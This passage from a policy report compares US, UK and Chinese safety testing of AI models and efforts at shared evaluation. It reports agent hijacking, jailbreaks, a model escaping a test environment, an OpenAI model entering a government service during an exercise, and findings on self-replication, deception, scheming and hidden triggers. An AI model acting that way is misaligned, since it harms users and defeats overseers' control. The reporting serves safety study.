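| Agent hijacking | Gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task | DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely to obey than American frontier models |
| Compliance with malicious requests | Made openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals | DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent, the American models to 8 per cent |
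| Communist Party narratives | Asked politically sensitive questions and counted inaccurate and misleading Party narratives in the answers | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |
| Capability | Set software engineering and cyber tasks, among others | The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of these tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | Compared spending on 13 benchmarks | One American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance |

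An AI agent that sorts email might open a message containing an instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and copied out login details. The ratio of 12 does not show how common this was, since rates of 12 and 1 per cent would give the same ratio as rates of 60 and 5 per cent.

The result for malicious requests is easier to interpret because CAISI gave both percentages. It measures how easily someone could misuse the unmodified models, but not how much harm the answers could do.

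CAISI also measured price and popularity, which are not hazards but matter to a government that fears losing a market to a rival. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But a model that is worse at cyberattacks is good news for anyone worried about catastrophic capabilities.

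### Political answers as a safety matter

The fourfold difference CAISI found in how often models repeated Party narratives corresponds to a gap of a few percentage points. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading Party talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

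In December 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. It calculated a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the Party's talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. The model scored about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and showed very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. These figures can't be compared with September's because the questions had changed.

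China's registration standard also makes political answers part of a safety test. In both China and the United States, testers compare a chatbot's answers with a list of unacceptable statements, and officials connect a bad result with national security. If a user asked about the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, an answer that described the shootings would probably fail the Chinese test. An answer that praised the army for restoring order would probably pass that test and count against the model in Washington.

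The comparison is unfair to CAISI in some respects. In September it counted inaccurate or misleading narratives, whereas a true statement can fail the Chinese test. An American company can also release a model that CAISI has criticised, while a Chinese company must submit its test materials to register a chatbot. CAISI was also examining models from a foreign rival whose government tells companies what their products may say. The score is useful to a buyer who wants reliable answers about Chinese history.

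CAISI's December score measures a chatbot's agreement with government talking points, some of which may be true. CAISI also labels a higher score "more censored", although repeating a slogan is different from refusing to answer. Officials in Beijing would have no reason to accept Washington's list of misleading narratives.

The tests cover similar hazards and use similar methods, but their results lead to very different consequences. The two governments' disagreement over which answers are correct need not prevent them from sharing a cyber test, because CAISI can run one without asking about politics. It did so in 2026, when its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contained no test of Party narratives.

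CAISI gave no reason for the omission, and the test may return. By November 2026 the office had changed its name to include "Super Intelligence," Trump's term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems among the office's duties.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

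The main result of CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro was that the model lagged about eight months behind the American frontier. To calculate this, CAISI borrowed a method that psychologists use to score exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts the models' abilities into points, so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800. With a lead of 460 points, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of V4 Pro (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

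DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was two months old. CAISI rated Opus 4.6 higher, at 999 points, which meant it would solve about 76 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. The results differed because DeepSeek selected the benchmarks it reported, while CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results and included some tests that were not public.

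Private tests help because a model's training data may include questions from public tests. Outsiders can rarely check this for DeepSeek's models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* points out that the company's disclosure for an earlier model, V3, does not distinguish between data the company collected from the web and existing public datasets.

Only one of CAISI's nine benchmarks for V4 Pro concerned cyberattacks, and none concerned weapons. The others covered mathematics, science, abstract reasoning and software engineering. The eight-month figure is therefore a much better measure of the race with China than of how dangerous the model is.

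### Hacking tests on Z.ai's models

In its next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI examined misuse more closely. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from another Beijing company, formerly known as Zhipu AI. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it, so DeepSeek's poor result ten months earlier does not apply to all Chinese models. The closed American models still resisted for longer when CAISI's software tailored attacks to each model.

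CAISI also sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. CAISI then gave it ten longer tasks in which it had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. These tasks included no stated malicious purpose, and the model never refused. A tester who had used only the 30 requests would have thought the model quite safe.

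GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how readily the model answers such questions, not whether it can answer them usefully.

American models scored highest at attacking computers. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the available marks. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 earned 38.1 per cent, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2. CAISI published these figures to assess GLM-5.2, but they also give some support to Chen Yixin's worry about American models.

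Four organisations have given public judgements of the cyber abilities of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3:

- Z.ai itself warned in August that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
- CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September.
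- Anthropic, a competitor, reached a similar view of its abilities that month. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that its ability to write attack code was more than double that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report.

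Anthropic had a commercial reason to criticise GLM-5.3, and Japan is an American ally. Z.ai's warning is the most persuasive of the four because it came from a Chinese company, though a developer may also want to advertise how powerful its product is. Z.ai and Anthropic agreed about the hazard and roughly about the measurement, but they handled release differently. Z.ai released the weights after the two weeks, whereas Anthropic had at first given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

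### What UK AISI measures

UK AISI tests models' cyber skills, ability to help with biology and chemistry, safeguards and capacity to escape control. It also studies persuasion and other effects on society. In December 2025 it compiled two years of results in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, calling the Trends Report the most robust public evidence from any government body of how quickly frontier AI was advancing.

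In cybersecurity, models completed about half of the tasks a beginner in the profession could do, up from under 9 per cent in 2023. In 2025 the institute first saw a model complete a task meant for an expert with ten years' experience. Models outperformed researchers with doctorates on some biology and chemistry tests.

UK AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the work was getting harder. One model took the testers about 40 times longer to break than another released six months earlier. They also tested some of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Success rates on these tests rose steeply between 2023 and 2025, but only in simplified settings where nobody was trying to stop the model.

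These findings mostly describe trends across many models, whereas CAISI's reports judge Chinese models by name. Each approach fits how that government described the threat. British ministers worried about AI from any country, while Lutnick wanted to know whether America was winning.

In 2026 UK AISI also examined some of the models that CAISI had tested. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute found a shrinking gap in cyber skills between open-weight models and the best closed ones, and that it cited GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as recent examples. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber skills of Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. Both institutes concluded that open models were close behind, though UK AISI compared them with closed models and CAISI mostly compared Chinese models with American ones.

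### The test of Kimi K3

The institutes worked together on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a week after its release and a few days before the company planned to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattacks. Its two main tests gave these results:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable models |
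|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that the model used to gain full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated attack of 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

The simulated attack uses an invented company network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had completed it in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own if somebody gave it initial access and told it to. But the network had no human defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack.

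Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers ran the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, so the scores compare what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

In a separate test by the American firm Frontier Security, Kimi K3 got past a test environment that UK AISI had developed, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*.

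### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

The closest Chinese counterpart to these reports comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute backed by Shanghai's city government. The lab is not a regulator and can't stop a company from releasing a model, but its director chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, so its methods could influence national standards. CAICT is more official, but its published results from 2025 did not cover catastrophic capabilities.

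The laboratory wrote its risk framework with Concordia AI. For each risk, researchers consider where a model would operate, who or what could cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. They set two thresholds. A yellow line gives early warning, and a red line marks a danger they consider intolerable. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model with routine monitoring. Between the lines, it should add safeguards and control who uses the model. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development or release.

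Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested recent Chinese and American models in seven areas:

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model past the yellow line |
| AI research that people do not control | No model past the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Deception and scheming | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
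| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models above the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Researchers could not rule out that most models were above the yellow line |
| Collusion between AI systems | No model past the red line |

No model crossed a red line in any area. The cyber result now looks outdated, because a year later Z.ai considered GLM-5.3's hacking skills serious enough to delay releasing the model's weights.

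The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (version 1.5), uses more complex cyber scenarios and tests whether one model can persuade another. It also examines "mis-evolution", the researchers' term for agents changing for the worse as they add to their own memory and tools, and tests countermeasures. Its five areas do not include weapons or collusion.

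None of the seven areas in the first report concerns the Party's reputation or socialist values. This is good evidence that some Chinese testers treat catastrophic capabilities as a concern in themselves, although researchers may find it easier than officials to leave politics aside.

Like the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance does this work. It and its partners published a frontier-risk benchmark in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Among Chinese companies, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, while Z.ai worked with Concordia AI on the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November.

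### The tested hazards side by side

The table covers published work only, and CAISI's column covers its reports on Chinese models since September 2025.

| Subject | CAISI | UK AISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Willingness to answer sensitive biology questions | Tested | Tested in 2025 |
| Jailbreaks and hijacking | Both tested | Jailbreaks tested | Not a separate risk area |
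| Self-replication | Not reported | Tested | Tested |
| Persuasion | Not reported | Tested | Tested |
| Party narratives | Tested in 2025 | Not reported | Not reported |
| National lead in AI | Measured | Not a main subject | Not a risk area |

On this evidence, UK AISI tests for more of the same hazards as a state-backed Chinese laboratory than as CAISI, its closest partner. That is hard to explain if a government's fears about other states determine what its testers measure. The overlap is weaker at the other layers of a standard. Two teams can both test self-replication but use different tasks and protocols, and only the Shanghai laboratory attaches public thresholds and consequences to its tests.

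### What outsiders cannot check

CAISI also tests American models under its agreements with companies, but it rarely publishes the results. In NIST's list of CAISI news, all the model assessments since September 2025 concern Chinese models. The list also includes an older joint test with UK AISI, from when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. American models now appear mainly for comparison with Chinese ones, so readers learn their hacking scores but little about their other dangers. The unpublished reports may contain secrets or belong to the companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI hasn't tested for a hazard or has kept the results private.

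Testers also differ in their access to models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and the American companies gave CAISI versions of their closed models with some safeguards switched off. Researchers in Shanghai can examine Chinese open models just as thoroughly, but they usually have to test closed American models through the services that customers use, where refusals can hide what a model can do. CAISI's safeguard tests were also uneven, because the American models had their companies' extra filters and GLM-5.2 ran without any that Z.ai might add to its own service. The comparison is still realistic for an attacker who downloads the weights, because that attacker wouldn't face Z.ai's filters either.

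Outsiders can repeat some of the tests. CAISI reproduced a few of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's published scores on public science and mathematics questions to check its own setup. But its tests for hijacking, malicious cyber requests and biology are private, because developers could train their models to pass them if they were published. As a result, Chinese engineers cannot verify the results by rerunning those tests.

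Small choices can affect results even on a public test. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in early July. Two weeks later, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 reported a score of 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 and did not explain the difference. If a government had set its threshold at 23 per cent, GLM-5.2 would have been below it in the first report and above it in the second.

A good score may also fail to reassure a government that distrusts the developer. In its November report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Chinese officials have a similar worry about foreign chips and software. A shared test can measure what a model does when asked to attack a network, but it is much less useful for proving that the model contains no hidden instruction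 that only its maker knows how to trigger.

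## Joint tests, expert statements and official talks

UK AISI and CAISI could test Kimi K3 together because Britain and the United States are close allies with similar testing offices. Wider cooperation has to include more governments, and eventually rivals. Attempts range from institutes running the same test in several countries to an emergency line between Washington and Beijing. So far, participants have agreed in the most detail on how to test the least dangerous subjects.

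### The network of testing institutes

The US government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. Most members were American allies or partners, which suggests that politics shaped the list, but China also had no comparable institute at the time. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that different fears about AI kept it out.

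In a pilot exercise that autumn, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering questions about a given text. None of these is a catastrophic capability. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to get comparable results when each used its own computers and software.

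Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025. Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Mandarin and Cantonese were also among them, although no Chinese institute took part. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and software marked the answers.

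The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the pattern varied with the type of harm. The software markers were also less reliable in some languages. The participants concluded that translations must suit the local culture, that testers should check the instructions they give to software markers, and that human markers need clearer rules.

Such differences may be due to chance. If the testers spread the prompts evenly, they had roughly 120 for each type of harm in each language. If a model answered acceptably 90 per cent of the time in English and 85 per cent in Telugu, the testers couldn't conclude that it was less safe in Telugu. With 120 unrelated prompts in each language, chance alone could produce a gap of about eight points. Comparing the answers to each prompt and its translation would give a more precise result.

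Whether a model passes can also depend on whether software or people mark its answers. If software accepted 92 per cent of the answers and people accepted 88 per cent, the model would reach a 90 per cent pass mark only when marked by software.

In the summer of 2025 the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led on cyberattacks. The institutes used tasks from public benchmarks and focused more on testing methods than on the models' scores. Methods need attention when testing agents because the tester must decide which tools an agent may use and how many steps it may take. An agent that runs out of steps halfway through an attack will fail a task it might have completed with more steps.

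The reports on the language and agent exercises name participants from nine of the ten founding members, but none from the United States, which had helped lead the pilot. The United States probably shares more of Britain's fears about AI than Kenya, which took part, so similar fears were not enough to keep the United States involved. CAISI continued to work directly with UK AISI, including on Kimi K3.

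In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety" and "security". In securitization theory this is a small act of desecuritization, because it presents the work as a technical matter for specialists. The name also helps governments that disagree about the threat stay in the group, since a member can care about measurement without stating its view of the threat.

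The network shows that governments can work on a shared measurement protocol, which speeches and declarations usually leave out. But its prompts about privacy and ordinary crime were much less sensitive than questions about growing a virus. Its cyber tasks came closest to testing a catastrophic capability, but they were already public.

### China's counterpart body

China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and includes the term "research network".

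The coalition includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A more surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry and had done little work on AI policy abroad. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may represent the interests of industrial growth among many people concerned with safety.

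The leading figures are well connected. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They say the government supports CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government. CnAISDA lists a Tsinghua address and telephone number.

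CnAISDA does not test models itself, though some of its members do. This arrangement lets the Party take part in international discussions without choosing one institution as the national tester or imposing new duties on Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mainly to get a place in those discussions. They also think several of the experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks and want common standards to reduce them.

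A foreign institute could therefore reach a useful but limited agreement with CnAISDA. CnAISDA could agree on research priorities and ask the Shanghai AI Laboratory to run a shared test on an open model. Its public role doesn't give it the power to make a company hand over an unreleased model, or to promise that the Cyberspace Administration would accept the test result. UK AISI can't compel companies either, but it belongs to a government department and can speak for it.

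### Red lines without numbers

Scientists from China and Western countries began looking for common ground before most of these institutes existed. In October 2023 a group of them met in Britain for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, all Turing Award winners, have signed statements from these meetings.

In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines. In their view, no AI system should:

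- copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these things.

They also asked for ways to measure whether a model was close to a line. At a meeting in Venice that September, they urged governments to set up national authorities that would register models and agree on "tripwires", or warning signs that require a response. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for outside evaluations of powerful models before deployment and for red lines that governments could verify.

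Like Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, the participants could only try to put the issue on the agenda of people with power. Their five lines cover more of the hazard layer than most official texts. The lines also contain thresholds, but only in words, so officials in the invented States A and B could both promise never to release a model that "substantially" helps a weapon maker and still disagree about which test score counts as substantial help.

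### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has tried to turn such concerns into a research programme. It invited scientists, companies and officials to a meeting in April 2025, which produced the first Singapore Consensus, and to another in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of the new version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

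The contributors include staff of UK AISI, the EU's AI Office, CAICT, and the Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also contributed, as did people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Nobody from a US government body is listed. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, sat on the steering committee with Yao and Xue Lan of CnAISDA.

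They agreed on what testers should learn to measure for each of several dangers:

| Danger | Priorities for testing |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Harder tests of attacking skill that keep up with the newest models |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Experiments that measure how much a model helps an attacker, with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk |
| Open-weight models | Tests after deliberate retraining for harmful use |
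| Loss of control | Tests that still work when a model recognizes them and hides its abilities |

This goes beyond listing hazards because it specifies a kind of test, an experiment that compares people with and without a model. It also favours the older American approach of measuring what a model adds to an attacker's abilities over CAICT's earlier content test, although two contributors were from CAICT.

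They did not agree on a set of questions, a number of attempts or a score. They say researchers still need to develop practical thresholds for biological risk, so even a group without diplomatic instructions had none ready to offer governments.

Casper and Mindermann call the consensus "not a policy document", and the contributors spoke only for themselves. The participation of Zhou and an employee of the EU's AI Office does not commit the Chinese government or the European Commission, so governments can ignore the text without breaking a promise. This probably makes agreement easier, because contributors don't need a ministry's permission to say that biology tests should improve.

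Experts who reach agreement can still influence their governments. Zhou could take a testing method from Singapore to TC260, where drafters could write it into a Chinese standard. Singer and colleagues argue that foreign ideas about AI safety had already reached China this way, without a treaty. But Chinese officials would choose their own pass mark, which might be quite different from a British one.

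Casper and Mindermann argue that competitors lose little by sharing safety research, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. That exception is important for catastrophic capabilities because questions that reveal how to repair a failed weapons experiment are hard to share, even between friendly scientists. A method for detecting a model that hides its skills is fairly easy to share.

### One dialogue with two names

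American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI during Biden's presidency, in Geneva in 2024. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported the talks because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it would also give Chinese testers a good reason to reveal as little as possible.

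Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). China's state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

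Four days later Xi visited the White House. The two governments then published almost the same text under different names, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side:

| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits "related to SI" | To exchange views on risks and benefits "related to AI" |
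| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency line | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese text kept the old term. The governments therefore made the same two promises while using different names for the technology, which fits the view that cooperation does not need a common language of threat. However, they promised only to talk and to open an incident channel.

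Economic officials led the preparations. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue had taken place within the September trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in trade talks is a practical way to keep it on the agenda, since both sides want to continue trading, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt discussions about model tests.

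The two governments disagreed about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). By late October, officials were still discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

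Bessent came closest to proposing shared evaluation in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could reach the protocol layer if testers explained how many attempts they allow and how they switch off refusals, but it could also be limited to general presentations without those details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing as a subject.

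### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

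The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise from the same interview. The first is that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second, narrower version is that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". An automatic gun that shoots down an incoming missile would probably break the first but might satisfy the second. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

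The pledge goes further than one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It has little to do with evaluation, because a model's skill at planning an attack does not depend on whether an officer must approve the plan. A capability test therefore could not show that an army had kept the pledge.

Trump and Bessent did not mention an exchange of testing methods among the results of the meeting, although Bessent had predicted one nine days before it. In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He had spoken of common threats in September, but this time he described China's own AI as the threat. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December.

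### Which incidents trigger an alert

Nobody has publicly defined the incidents that either government must report. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the contents of a notification were also unclear. Almost two months later, according to EconoTimes, the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

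Bessent's September proposal covered incidents that could affect national security, but the White House's published text refers only to "SI incidents". The difference matters because Chinese officials use the word anquan for many kinds of problems. If faked videos caused a panic in a Chinese city, Chen Yixin would probably count that as a security incident, and might expect Washington to report a foreign campaign of that kind. American officials would probably see it as a free speech dispute.

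An agreed definition of the hazard matters more for an alert line than for a shared test. Governments could leave such videos out of a test, but the official on duty at an alert line has to decide whether an unexpected event belongs on it.

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's government learned of the intrusion only in September. If the service had been Chinese, OpenAI might have treated the intrusion as an engineering mistake while China's Ministry of State Security investigated it as an American cyberattack. A warning from Washington could have prevented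 that misunderstanding, but only if OpenAI had told the US government quickly.

Christopher LaRoche sees the same danger in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes. Without shared criteria for a warning and agreement on how to respond, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Others see some value in the line even before these details are settled. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

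The channel also reverses the usual order of the layers, because the two governments have agreed on a consequence, informing each other, without first agreeing on a threshold for it. Each can therefore decide that an embarrassing incident was not serious enough to report. A shared test could partly define the threshold. For example, officials might agree to send an alert whenever a model breaks out of a test environment and enters an outside network. They would not need a common theory of AI safety, but both governments would have to make companies report such escapes.

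### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

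The call is weaker in one respect than the September statement, in which the European Commission and the leaders of 21 countries asked for mandatory testing. But most of those governments have no frontier developer to test, while OpenAI and Anthropic can give outsiders access to their own models. The companies' promise could have practical results without a treaty, although the phrase "where appropriate" gives them wide discretion to refuse.

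On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader appeal, asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The appeal has no signatories, and Guterres cannot order governments to negotiate. China already wants the UN to take the lead, which may make American officials more suspicious of the idea. Four days before the appeal, Trump had rejected global rules at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

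### The layers each effort reached

The table gives the furthest point of agreement in each effort. It leaves out CnAISDA because CnAISDA is an organization that could take part in an agreement, not an agreement itself.

| Effort | American and Chinese participation | What the participants agreed on | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | The US in the pilot; China absent | Shared tasks and parts of a protocol, mostly for less dangerous subjects | Weapons tests, thresholds, consequences |
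| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists from both countries | Hazards, and thresholds in words | Tasks, protocols, numbers |
| Singapore Consensus | Scientists and companies from both; no US agency listed | Hazards and types of test | Exact tasks, protocols, thresholds, consequences |
| US-China dialogue | Both governments | A promise to send alerts about incidents | Hazards, tests, thresholds |
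| Paris Call | American companies, but neither government | Outside testing in some cases, and alerts | Tasks, protocols, thresholds |
| UN appeal | Addressed to every country | Nothing yet | All five layers |

No effort that includes both the American and Chinese governments has produced a shared test. Yet Chinese, American and European experts agreed on hazards and even on types of test, despite their very different political systems. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts also found shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks in an unofficial series of talks on AI and national security. So although the lack of a shared test seems to support the view that different ideas of the threat block cooperation, the disagreement is unlikely to be about the science of what to measure.

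Secrecy and rivalry explain more of the failure. Officials must consider what a test would reveal about their own laboratories, and who would use the results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, though distrust could slow even that. The network's institutes began in much the same way, with an open model and harmless questions, but they had the advantage of already being on friendly terms.

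## Cases where rivals shared a measurement, and cases where they did not

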